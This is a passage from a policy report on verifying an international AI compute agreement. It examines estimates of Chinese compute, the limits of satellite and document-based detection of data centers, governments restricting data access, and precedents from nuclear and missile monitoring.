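| Alibaba Zhangbei | Hebei | 32,000 H100e |
| Total | | 337,000 H100e |

Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips made up a third of China's compute implies a total of about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have* puts the total at 2.8 million, including about 1 million in other countries that Chinese companies use remotely. Its author would be "shocked" if the estimate were much more accurate than an order of magnitude. If 1.8 to 2 million H100e are inside China, the five sites hold 17 to 19 percent of them. China has also added chips since then. Adding just the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would cut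 the share to about 12 percent.

This low share is weak evidence of concealment. The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape* reports that people driving through one industrial zone in Ulanqab can see more than thirty data centers. Many may do no AI work, but nobody is hiding them, and only two of the five sites in the table are in that city. Epoch AI also withholds some of what it knows. In an older dataset, described in *GPU Clusters*, it removes the names of Chinese sites and rounds their figures to protect its sources.

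The amount of compute at a site can still be uncertain after the site is added to the list. On November 6, Epoch AI cut its compute estimate for Huawei Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents, while leaving its power estimate almost unchanged, because it had revised its assumptions about which chips were inside.

### Thirty-nine data centers in the west

Chinese officials publish a lot about data centers, and searching their documents carefully can reveal sites that satellites would probably miss. In 2025, Bloomberg investigated planned data centers in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai using official filings and tenders, images, and visits. It found that local authorities had approved 39 of them, which were to contain more than 115,000 of Nvidia's restricted Hopper chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*.

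One planned center accounted for about 80,500 of the chips. At roughly 1,450 watts per H100, it would need about 117 MW of IT power and would be easy to see once built. The other 38 would share about 34,500 chips, averaging around 900 chips and 1.3 MW each. A data center that small can use the same cooling units as a supermarket, so documents were probably the only practical way to find most of them.

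The documents did not show whether the chips existed, because an approval records what a developer hopes to install. It was also unclear where the developers would get so many restricted chips. If they had obtained all 115,000, these projects would account for about 17 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025.

One center was already built and reportedly had computing power equal to about 12,000 H100s, according to 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. But that figure measures computing power, which about 15,600 of Huawei's 910Cs would also provide.

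A finished building may also be partly empty. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* argues that China can build a 1 GW shell much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. A 1 GW site would power about 720,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, at the ratio of power to compute that Epoch AI estimates for VNET's site in Ulanqab. Huawei reportedly shipped only about 812,000 AI chips of all kinds in a year.

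### How much fits below 100 megawatts

A site with a total power of 100 MW is near the lower edge of what outsiders can easily track. With a PUE of 1.4, about 71 MW of that power would reach the computing equipment. Epoch AI's formula then gives:

71.4 MW ÷ 1,450 W per chip ≈ 49,000 H100s

If the 100 MW were IT power, the site would hold 69,000 H100e. Either way, it would hold thousands of times the 16 H100e that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at the speed the draft assumes.

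| H100s | IT power | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.02 MW | 200 years |
| 5,000 | 7 MW | 8 months |
| 13,000 | 19 MW | 3 months |
| 49,000 | 71 MW | 24 days |

A search that found every site above 100 MW could therefore miss one able to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, because 13,000 H100s need only about 27 MW in total. Such a site will also need less power as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times more work per watt each year. If that continued for four years, matching those 13,000 H100s would take about 3 MW of IT power instead of 19.

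### Whether a state could hide a large site

Epoch AI argues that large data centers can be found because the massive chillers that cool them are hard to hide. This is convincing for the largest sites. A 1 GW data center uses as much electricity as about a million American homes. The companies that Epoch AI had tracked by late 2025 needed between 1 and 3.6 years to reach that size, so satellites would have many chances to photograph the construction.

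The evidence comes from companies that weren't trying to hide, though. Most had announced their projects, and Epoch AI looked for chillers in places it already had reason to examine. A government could keep the project out of the news and put the cooling equipment somewhere less conspicuous. It would still have trouble hiding a gigawatt of heat and the matching power supply, but nobody knows how long the search would take.

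*Mechanisms to Verify*, by Scher and Thiergart of MIRI, agrees that a site with 100,000 H100s would probably be detectable, but expects a violator to avoid building one. The violator could instead divide the chips among 20 data centers with 5,000 each and train a single model across all of them. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers, though over its own very fast network. Dispersed training may be less efficient, but the paper notes that a state could afford even a 30 percent increase in cost.

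Each of the 20 sites would need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of that size if it had the chips. The state might not need a new building, because about 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 MW of capacity, according to an estimate they cite.

Dispersal does give investigators more chances. If they had an independent 5 percent chance of finding each site, they would have a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one of the 20. But a violator who needed only 13,000 chips could spread them over three sites, which would lower that chance to 14 percent. The chances would probably not be independent, because a disguise that worked at one site would tend to work at the others, and a single defector who knew the whole plan could expose them all.

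For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory and use data center monitoring as a second check. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate checking known sites from ruling out hidden data centers and large dispersed collections of chips. For the latter, they would rely mainly on whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies, with satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements.

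The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are considering data centers of different sizes. If an agreement limited only sites above 100,000 H100e, satellite searches would probably make cheating risky. If the limit were 16 H100e, the searches would miss nearly all undeclared sites. Between those sizes, satellites may still force a violator to use smaller clusters, which would be slower and more expensive to run. Tracking chips would make up for what satellites miss, but only if the chip count were reliable, and estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 805,000.

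### Shared and converted buildings

Some large clusters occupy part of an ordinary building. xAI has about 11,000 H100s and 1,400 older A100s in a data center in Atlanta that it shares with other tenants. Epoch AI knows about them from documents submitted to a county development authority and reported by Business Insider. Epoch AI could not use its cooling model because the equipment outside also serves the other tenants. Satellite images from August 2025 and July 2026 show no significant change to the building, according to Globaia's copy of the data.

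This cluster could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over 100 days at the speed the MIRI draft assumes. Without the financing papers, outsiders would have had little reason to suspect it existed.

An agreement could require governments to declare every data center above, say, 5 MW, whatever its purpose. Investigators could then concentrate on buildings missing from the list. Scher and Thiergart point out that there are hundreds or thousands of such data centers, most of them without AI chips, and that some run classified government networks. Governments would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors into those, so a violator might hide AI chips there.

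### Electricity records

A utility usually knows which of its customers use tens of megawatts. In the United States, some of this information becomes public. For example, the grid operator MISO reported large new loads in 2024, many of them data centers. Epoch AI uses such reports as leads.

National electricity statistics are far too coarse to reveal a single data center. A 100 MW site running at 70 percent of its capacity would use about 0.6 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.006 percent of the roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours China consumes. An investigator would need records for individual substations, which a government could withhold or alter. Even accurate records would include smelters, chemical plants and other heavy users, so the investigator would still have to work out which customers were data centers.

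A violator could also avoid drawing power from the grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each able to produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They think a state could secretly obtain hundreds of megawatts for dispersed training, though not easily.

### Letting software search the images

Software trained on pictures of known data centers could flag similar buildings elsewhere, and it could examine far more images than people can. But sharp images of a whole country would be expensive. The cheapest commercial images cost about $15 per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so photographing all of China once would cost about $144 million. It would be cheaper to run the software on free images first to look for newly cleared land and large roofs, then buy sharp images of only the most suspicious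 places.

That approach would miss data centers that owners upgrade without clearing land, as Alibaba did when it fitted new chillers to existing buildings at Zhangbei. Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database, which would supply the training examples, are American, so software that learned to look for open-air substations could miss China's indoor ones. The software would also learn from buildings that companies had made no effort to disguise.

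Even a low error rate would also produce many false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged one in 200 of a country's 200,000 large industrial buildings, analysts would have to rule out 1,000 buildings. Sharp images of all of them would cost about $1 million in total, but might not be enough to settle the hardest cases.

### Measuring the chance of detection

The 46 percent coverage figure depends on how many sites Epoch AI has had time to study, and almost all of their owners were content for people to know about them, so it does not measure the chance of finding a secret site. Epoch AI's methodology gives the accuracy of its power estimates but no rate for finding unknown sites. The Federation of American Scientists wrote that it could find no public baseline assessment of what satellite images can and cannot do for tracking data centers.

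A blind test would better measure how reliably a team can find undeclared data centers. The organizers would choose a region where they knew every large data center, withhold the list, and ask a team to search without using news reports or company announcements. They would count the sites the team missed and the ordinary buildings it wrongly flagged. The test would need to be fairly large, because even if the team found all 20 sites in a region, its true detection rate could be as low as 86 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ideally, the test would also include some disguised sites, which would be harder to find.

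Researchers could also estimate the total number of data centers by comparing two separately compiled lists, as biologists do to estimate animal populations. If one team found 60 sites, another found 50, and 30 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 60 × 50 ÷ 30, or 100. This works only if the teams find sites independently. Two teams that read the same news would find many of the same sites, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate would also leave out sites with no public trace, since they would have almost no chance of appearing on either list.

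## Loss of access to data and pressure on its suppliers

Outsiders looking for undeclared data centers rely on lists, images and documents that mostly belong to someone else. A government may find it easier to close a company register, detain researchers or ask satellite firms to withhold images than to disguise a building. Governments have done all three since 2022, usually for reasons unrelated to AI chips.

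### China's closed databases and missing statistics

Wind Information, China's leading supplier of financial data, told customers at the end of 2022 that it would limit foreign access to some business and economic data. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributes this to a request from the Cyberspace Administration of China and to that regulator's data rules, which took effect on September 1, 2022. Foreign clients then lost access to Wind's company registry, according to Bloomberg News' *China restricts overseas access to corporate registry databases* (2023). WMBD Radio reported that a salesperson told one user in Hong Kong that shareholding structures were unavailable because of the law on cross-border data. Investigators use these records to connect shell companies with their owners.

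Two company databases, Qichacha and TianYanCha, also shut out foreign users for at least several months, according to Kitco's *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023). On April 1, 2023, the academic database CNKI cut foreign universities off from dissertations, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and the census. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023) attributed this to an apparent directive from the security services.

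The closures did not block all access. Researchers said they could continue their work, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023). Shen reported in *Chinese corporate data provider Qichacha to launch overseas platform after Beijing approval* that Qichacha later won the regulator's approval for an overseas platform. But a platform that needs the regulator's approval is poorly suited to investigating a company that the government wants to protect.

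Official statistics have disappeared too. Feng and Douglas (2025), in *How Bad Is China's Economy?*, found that Chinese officials had stopped publishing hundreds of data points, including figures on land sales, foreign investment, cremations and soy sauce, mostly without giving a reason. They report that economists have turned to substitutes such as box office revenue, nighttime lights and the operating rates of cement factories. Such substitutes work for a whole economy because its activity can be observed in many ways, but nothing similar could replace a procurement notice that names the buyer of a particular server.

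China's bureau of statistics suspended its youth unemployment rate in August 2023, two months after the rate had hit a record 21.3 percent, saying it needed to improve the survey (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). *China will no longer publish (bad) youth unemployment data* (The China Project, 2023) reported that the bureau's spokesman questioned whether students looking for work before graduation should count. In January 2024 the bureau resumed publication without students and put the December rate at 14.9 percent. The explanation was at least partly true, but nobody could compare the new figures with the old ones. A government could make its chip import figures similarly hard to compare by changing which products its customs service counts as servers.

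In November 2025 China's housing ministry told two private firms to stop publishing home sales figures until further notice, according to Trivium China's *Authorities order property data firms to stop publishing developer sales stats* (2025). Institutions that paid could still get the figures if they kept them confidential. A treaty body that bought supply chain data on those terms could obtain evidence of a violation but could not show it to anyone.

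### Mintz, Capvision and TechInsights

In March 2023 Chinese authorities closed the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained its five Chinese employees. Hong Kong Free Press (2023) reported that Mintz said it had received no legal notice of a case. In July the Beijing statistics bureau ruled that the firm had broken two regulations by carrying out "foreign-related statistical investigations" without approval, according to CNN (2023). The bureau counted 37 investigations between March 2019 and July 2022. It confiscated 5.34 million yuan in proceeds and fined Mintz the same amount, for a total of about $1.5 million, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

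The proceeds average about $20,000 per investigation, so these were probably ordinary jobs. A firm like Mintz could survive the fine. The detentions were a much stronger deterrent because they lasted about two years. *China frees Mintz employees as it woos top global companies* (Wong, 2025) reports that the employees were freed only in about March 2025. Unapproved statistical work hardly explains such a long detention, and the authorities have not publicly given a fuller account.

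The Independent's *China frees staff of US consulting firm after two years in prison* describes the Mintz raid as the first in a series of raids that also included the consultancies Bain and Capvision. Capvision, which the authorities raided in spring 2023, arranges paid conversations between clients and industry experts. Analysts depend on similar conversations for their foundry checks. According to the consultancy FrontierView, China also revised its anti-espionage law that year to give all "documents, data, materials, and items related to national security and interests" the same protection as state secrets. FrontierView also reports that the research group Forrester dismissed most of its China analysts and closed its office there.

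The case closest to chip monitoring is China's action against TechInsights, the company that found the TSMC dies in Huawei's hardware. On October 9, 2025, the Commerce Ministry put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entity List. According to Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025), the order forbids people and organizations in China to do business with the company, and especially to send it data or sensitive information. A dealer in Shenzhen who sold TechInsights an Ascend card would now be breaking the law. TechInsights could still buy cards through intermediaries abroad, but their origin would be harder to establish.

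### How far Decree 834 reaches

China's premier, Li Qiang, signed State Council Decree 834 on March 31, 2026, and it took effect on publication on April 7. Under Article 13, the authorities can act against anyone who investigates or collects information about supply chains within China in violation of laws or other state rules, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers* (2026).

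Read literally, the article covers only research that already breaks some other rule, but lawyers are advising clients to be more cautious. Morgan Lewis' *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026) recommends assuming that any structured collection of data about a Chinese company's supply chain could attract scrutiny, especially if the data goes abroad. Its examples include mapping a supplier's capacity, which an analyst does to estimate SMIC's output. *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, similarly warns that audits required by Western governments may be illegal under Article 13.

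On November 30, three US agencies warned American companies about Decree 834 and five other Chinese decrees, saying that due diligence and audits could trigger penalties (Stan, 2026, *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees*). China's Commerce Ministry rejected the assessment the next day (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms*). The US government has an interest in reading Decree 834 broadly, and how Chinese officials enforce it will matter more than how either side describes it.

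Article 13 applies to collection "within China". An analyst in California can still study satellite images or Malaysian customs records, but an engineer in Shanghai who answers that analyst's questions takes a risk. Vague rules may therefore do the most damage to the human sources that estimates of Chinese production depend on.

### Six days in Ukraine, four months in the Middle East

On March 6, 2025, Ukrainian forces lost access to images from the American satellite company Maxar, according to Seyler (2025). They had been getting the images through a US government portal. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the portal, suspended Ukraine's access after President Trump paused intelligence sharing. This needed no new law, because the US government was withholding images it had bought. Maxar said each customer decides how to share its data, Arab News reported.

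Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine's access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025) cites several industry sources who said the US government had not stopped their companies from photographing Ukraine. Access was back by March 12, a day after US-Ukrainian talks in Jeddah, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Maxar reportedly restores Ukraine's access to high-resolution satellite imagery*. A six-day interruption would matter little to someone monitoring a data center that takes two years to build.

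A longer restriction followed in 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Planet Labs, a Californian company with a large fleet of imaging satellites, delayed its pictures of the region and then withheld them. The table takes its sequence of events from The American Bazaar (2026) and adds details from *US Satellite Firm Blacks Out Iran War Images Per US Government Request* and Briefly's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. The end date comes from SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026).

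| Date in 2026 | Planet's policy | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | 96-hour delay for images of the Gulf states | Risk to allied forces |
| Later in March | Two-week delay, extended to all of Iran and nearby allied bases | Planet's own decision, after consulting experts in and outside government |
| April 4 | Indefinite withholding of images taken since March 9, with case-by-case exceptions | Request from the US government |
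| By July 5 | Restrictions on the archive lifted | None reported |

US law allows the Commerce Department to order licensed satellite operators to limit their imaging for national security reasons. In April, however, the government asked all providers to act "voluntarily", according to Planet's email to customers, quoted in The Free Press Journal. Vantor (formerly Maxar) also restricted images of parts of the Middle East but said it was not responding to a specific US request, according to Gohd's *'It probably will start a precedent'*.

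Planet also withdrew images it had already released. On March 6, one researcher found that images of the Iranian coast available the day before were gone, according to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, which cited The Economist. The April policy applied retroactively to almost four weeks of images. Planet had been delaying images by two weeks until then, so it had presumably released those from March 9 to about March 21 before removing them.

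The restrictions were not aimed at AI, but they covered the Gulf states, where the Ajman data center that the Federation of American Scientists studied was still under construction. Free Sentinel-2 images could have shown new buildings there but not their cooling equipment, and four months could be long enough for a prohibited training run.

### Evidence under one side's control

Planet, Vantor, Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis are all American. If they reported an undeclared data center in Inner Mongolia, Beijing could accept that the image was genuine but object that they might withhold a similar image from Texas. Their record in 2026 would support that objection.

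If companies release data selectively, a lack of reported violations is weaker evidence of compliance. Suppose satellites would reveal 60 percent of large undeclared American sites, but Washington could persuade companies to withhold half of those images. China's chance of learning about a given American site would fall to 30 percent, while the American chance of learning about a Chinese site would stay at 60 percent. China has its own satellites, including commercial ones, but Washington would distrust their evidence because Beijing could also influence which images are released.

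Customers create subtler conflicts. Maxar said in 2025 that it had contracts with the US government and dozens of allied and partner nations. A company with customers like these can refuse a voluntary request, but refusing might hurt its chances of renewing its contracts. Intelligence agencies may also supply information, not just buy it. The CSIS count of Huawei's TSMC-made dies came from government officials, and Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask how many other estimates presented as independent did too.

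Investors pay to learn things before other people do, so a research firm that discovered a violation likely to move Nvidia's share price would have a reason to tell its subscribers before the treaty body. Firms that sell to chipmakers have a different conflict of interest, because a finding against Huawei may please customers that compete with it. These conflicts don't make the findings false, and TechInsights was right about the TSMC dies regardless of who bought its reports.

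Disclosing major customers would help somewhat. US accounting rules already require listed companies to report when a single customer provides at least 10 percent of revenue, though not necessarily to name the customer. A treaty body could require any firm whose evidence it used to name these customers, and could refuse evidence that the firm had given to subscribers first.

### When missing data is a warning

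The loss of a data source is weak evidence of cheating on its own, because sources often disappear for ordinary reasons. Agencies revise their methods, privacy laws change, data firms go bankrupt and satellites break. If a treaty body followed 40 sources and each had a 5 percent chance of disappearing in a given year for such reasons, it would lose two a year on average and at least one in 87 percent of years.

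Suppose the body thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a government is cheating. It also thinks a cheating government would close a particular customs database with a probability of 50 percent, and an honest one with a probability of 10 percent. If the database closes, the chance of cheating rises to:

(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 21 percent

That would justify a formal question, and perhaps a closer look at satellite images, but not an accusation. The signal would be stronger if several sources on the same subject disappeared together while unrelated ones continued. China restricted access to its company databases before anyone was negotiating a compute agreement, so the parties could infer almost nothing about chips from that loss. They would need a list of what was available on the day they signed to notice later losses.

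### Spare suppliers, archives and published methods

Using several suppliers protects against losing access to data only if the same event is unlikely to stop them all. If three satellite companies each had an independent 20 percent chance of being unavailable, the chance of losing all three would be 0.8 percent. If all three would comply with the same government's request, that chance would be close to 20 percent. A treaty body would therefore do better with one American, one European and one Chinese supplier than with five American ones. European companies might still follow an American request during a shared crisis, so a supplier from a country aligned with neither the United States nor China would be more useful, if its images were sharp enough.

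Archives protect existing evidence if the treaty body holds its own copies, since a supplier's archive can shrink suddenly, as Planet's customers learned. The body would need contracts that let it keep images and show them to the parties. It would also need a dated digital fingerprint of each file to prove that nobody had altered it later. But old data loses value quickly. If the compute sold each quarter keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, records that stop today will cover only about 40 percent of all the compute sold by this time next year.

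Publishing methods does more to reduce distrust of the findings than to protect against losing access to data. Chinese engineers could repeat Epoch AI's cooling calculation on images from their own satellites, but they could not repeat a foundry check that relies on contacts the analyst won't identify. Publication also helps violators, who can read which cooling units the model recognizes and choose different ones. And a responsible analyst can't publish the names of human sources, especially after what happened to Mintz's employees.

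### Promises not to interfere

Cold War negotiators faced a version of this problem with spy satellites. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification of the other Party" and "not to use deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" by those means. The treaty did not require either side to change its existing construction practices. Under the same wording, China could keep building substations indoors, but could not start covering cooling towers to hide them from satellites.

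This language would protect government satellites, and perhaps images that a government buys. It would not cover Mintz, TechInsights or a subscriber to Qichacha, because private researchers are not among a state's technical means.

Later treaties came closer to what a compute agreement would need because they required governments to keep information available to the other side, whereas the 1972 clause had only barred them from interfering with the other side's satellites. Missiles on test flights transmit measurements called telemetry, which the other side could record. The SALT II treaty, signed in 1979 but never brought into force, prohibited "deliberate denial of telemetric information" when it impeded verification. The START treaty of 1991 banned most encryption of telemetry and required each side to hand over its recordings.

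A compute agreement could similarly list the customs data, company registers and procurement notices that each party must keep open to foreigners, and require notice and a reason before any change. Each government would promise not to punish people for collecting the listed information. China might not have to amend Decree 834, because Article 13 applies only to research that breaks another rule, and the State Council could issue a rule permitting this research. The United States would have to promise not to ask satellite companies to withhold images of data centers. It would surely want an exception for war, and China could reasonably ask for inspections of the affected sites whenever images were withheld for more than a few weeks.

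Such a clause would make missing data more informative, because an honest government would have a reason to keep its sources open. If the clause cut the chance that an honest government closed its customs database from 10 percent to 2 percent, and the chance that a cheating one did so from 50 to 25 percent, a closure would raise the probability of cheating from 5 percent to about 40 percent. Without the clause, a closure would raise it to only about 21 percent. The clause would have to cover companies too. Planet said the two-week delay in March was its own decision, and a promise that bound only the US government would not have prevented it.

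## How open sources have served nuclear and sanctions monitoring

Nuclear inspectors have combined public information with governments' declarations for about three decades, so their record is the closest precedent for verifying a compute agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has ties to the United Nations, does most of this work, checking that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Independent analysts have studied many of the same sites from outside and made some impressive finds, but they did not discover one reactor until after Israel had bombed it.

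### How the IAEA uses outside information

Under a safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers and install cameras. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), analysts in Vienna look for contradictions by comparing the declarations with inspection results, commercial satellite images, trade information and other open sources. If a state bought vacuum pumps that no declared plant needed, for example, the agency could ask why and request a visit.

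The agency also works out each state's possible routes to weapons material, including those through secret plants, and estimates how long each would take. Outside experts helped it define a model secret plant with standard processing times. The agency gives the most attention to routes that would take two years or less, or that use the most sensitive material.

The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025 and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA reports 1,768 images and 3,136 verifications for 2023, so the number of images grew by almost 60 percent in two years while field verifications fell slightly. But the agency applied safeguards at 1,367 facilities and other locations in 2023, and 2,800 images come to only about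 two a year for each. A compute treaty body that photographed 300 data centers every month would need 3,600 images a year. The published totals don't show how often an image led inspectors to something new.

The agency would like to use more radar and thermal images, but it depends on outside contributions for much of its new technology and describes its budgets as strained in *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026).

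For 2023, the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that *declared* nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 107 states. It reached the stronger conclusion, that *all* nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use, for only 74 states, since this requires judging that a state has no secret stock. Yet 142 states had accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Even with those rights, the agency needs time and evidence before it will rule out hidden activity.

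The International Atomic Energy Agency draws no conclusion for 13 states whose older agreements exempt them from giving an initial report of their nuclear material and suspend the agency's right to inspect. The agency could still buy satellite images and trade data on these states, so it evidently doesn't think outside information can replace a declaration and a right of access.

### A stated standard for detection

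The IAEA plans its inspections around a significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This figure allows for manufacturing losses and differs from a critical mass, the minimum needed for a chain reaction (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). Each type of material also has a timeliness goal, the period within which the agency aims to detect a sudden diversion.

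| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Natural uranium | 10 metric tons | One year |

The deadlines are based on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the underlying assumption that the state has already built and tested everything else. Heinonen (2017), a former head of IAEA safeguards, writes that in practice the agency puts more weight on whether a significant quantity has gone missing over the accounting period, usually a year, than on the shorter deadlines.

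A compute agreement could copy this approach, but the amount and the deadline would depend on each other, because a larger cluster finishes a prohibited training run sooner. The standard would work better as a limit of about 1.2 million H100-days, which is enough for 10²⁶ FLOP. Verifiers would then have less time to find a larger hidden stock.

Chips would be easier to account for than nuclear material in one respect, because a violator would have to hide a much larger share of the total. The IAEA had about 236,000 significant quantities under safeguards in 2023. If 13,000 H100e counted as one significant quantity, the world's stock of chips, which Epoch AI estimated at 20.2 million H100e in March 2026, would contain only about 1,550. But 1 part in 1,550 is 0.06 percent, and the best outside estimates of chip production have been wrong by 7 percent or more. The IAEA can work with such small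 fractions because operators declare their material and inspectors measure it.

### Vehicles outside a tunnel

In Iran, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a precise standard for detecting diversion but no access. Before the June 2025 war, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, according to *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026). At 60 percent, that would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. In July 2025 the agency reminded Iran of its goal of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a month (IAEA, 2025). Eleven months later, its chief still did not know how much of the uranium had survived the attacks or where it was.

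Satellite images helped the IAEA decide where to look. In February 2026 it told Iran that commercial images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where enriched uranium had been stored, and it asked for an inspection, according to a later agency report (IAEA, 2026). The vehicles could have been removing uranium, repairing the tunnels or doing something else. The agency also saw activity at two enrichment sites but said it could not confirm the purpose without access, Newsday reported.

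The IAEA stopped all its fieldwork in Iran that month, according to a statement to its board (IAEA, 2026). By early June it had inspected the Bushehr power plant but not the other sites. A diplomat told AFP that images had shown no further movement at Isfahan and Natanz since a new war began in February, according to SpaceWar's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*. The images were mildly reassuring about new activity but did not show whether someone had already moved the uranium.

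### Natanz and the Syrian reactor

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group told reporters in Washington about a secret nuclear site near Natanz, which it described as a fuel plant. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, a small research group, then searched commercial images of the area. In December they published pictures of large halls under construction below ground level, and judged that Iran was probably building a uranium enrichment plant. The IAEA's chief saw centrifuges there in February 2003.

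The images corrected an important mistake, since an enrichment plant can make weapons material. But the analysts had known roughly where to look, and people still dispute whether the opposition group's information came from its own sources or a foreign intelligence service. Iran also argued that it did not yet have to declare the plant, because the rules it followed required design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A compute agreement with a similar rule would let a state build a large data center and declare it only shortly before the chips arrived.

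No public tip pointed analysts to Syria's reactor before Israel bombed it in September 2007. It stood near the Euphrates in Deir ez-Zor province, and analysts later found the building in commercial images from as early as 2003, so anyone could have bought a picture of it in the four years before the strike. The Syrians had enclosed the reactor in a plain, boxy building and cooled it with river water, so it needed no cooling towers. An analyst using Epoch AI's method would have no fans to count at a data center cooled the same way.

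After the bombing, Syria cleared the ruins and put up another building. Inspectors visited in 2008 and found uranium particles, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor. The agency could establish much more after Bashar al-Assad fell and the new government let inspectors in. *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that, after visits in August 2026, the agency found that Assad's government had failed to report a reactor under construction, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel storage site. Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) reports that the new authorities had identified one of the locations for the inspectors.

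Inspectors found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, 55 tons of it in fuel rods, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. The total is about seven significant quantities. If Syria made the fuel for the reactor that Israel destroyed, it had kept the uranium hidden for at least 19 years. The IAEA's one-year detection goal did not help, because inspectors cannot notice the removal of material that was never in their inventory.

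### Missile silos in the desert

The best example of outsiders finding something without a public tip is the discovery of new missile silo fields in China in 2021. In June, analysts at the James Martin Center reported about 120 silos under construction near Yumen, in Gansu province. Within weeks, the Federation of American Scientists found about 110 more near Hami, in Xinjiang, and a US Air Force research institute then identified a smaller field in Inner Mongolia.

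The analysts knew from a missile training area that Chinese builders put large domes over silos during construction, so they searched deserts for more domes. The silos were about three kilometers apart in a regular grid, with little else around. Even so, work at Yumen had been under way for more than a year when the public learned of it. US Strategic Command replied that the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along, which suggests that American intelligence already knew.

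Outsiders could count the silos accurately but could not tell how many held missiles. Open Nuclear Network's *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification* describes similar work at nuclear test sites, where images show construction and other surface activity. Wasil and colleagues cite the network's discovery of new tunneling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's test site. A new tunnel may suggest preparations for a test but is weak evidence that one has taken place.

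A gigawatt data center in open country would resemble the silo fields, because it is large and looks familiar. Twenty clusters of 5,000 chips each in existing buildings would be more like the Syrian case.

### An empty tunnel at Kumchang-ri

Inspectors can also follow up a suspicion and find nothing. In August 1998 The New York Times reported that US intelligence had found a huge underground project at Kumchang-ri, North Korea, and suspected it was a secret reactor or plutonium extraction plant. Either would have violated a 1994 agreement that froze the country's plutonium program. North Korea initially demanded $300 million for a visit. It admitted an American team the following May, after months of talks and while Washington was sending large amounts of food aid.

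The team found unfinished, mostly empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that they held neither a reactor nor a plutonium plant, and that their layout was unsuitable for either, but it could not rule out some other nuclear use. Commercial analysts are likely to raise more false alarms of this kind, since US intelligence had much better satellites and still got it wrong.

The nine-month delay mattered less than it would for chips, because North Korea could not easily have removed all trace of a reactor and reshaped the tunnels around it. A government could empty a data hall of servers in days, so an agreement that allowed the data center inspections Wasil and colleagues propose would need a deadline measured in hours or days.

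These four cases are a poor basis for calculating a detection rate because they are famous and because the record omits any secret site that nobody has found.

### Tankers, customs codes and vetoes

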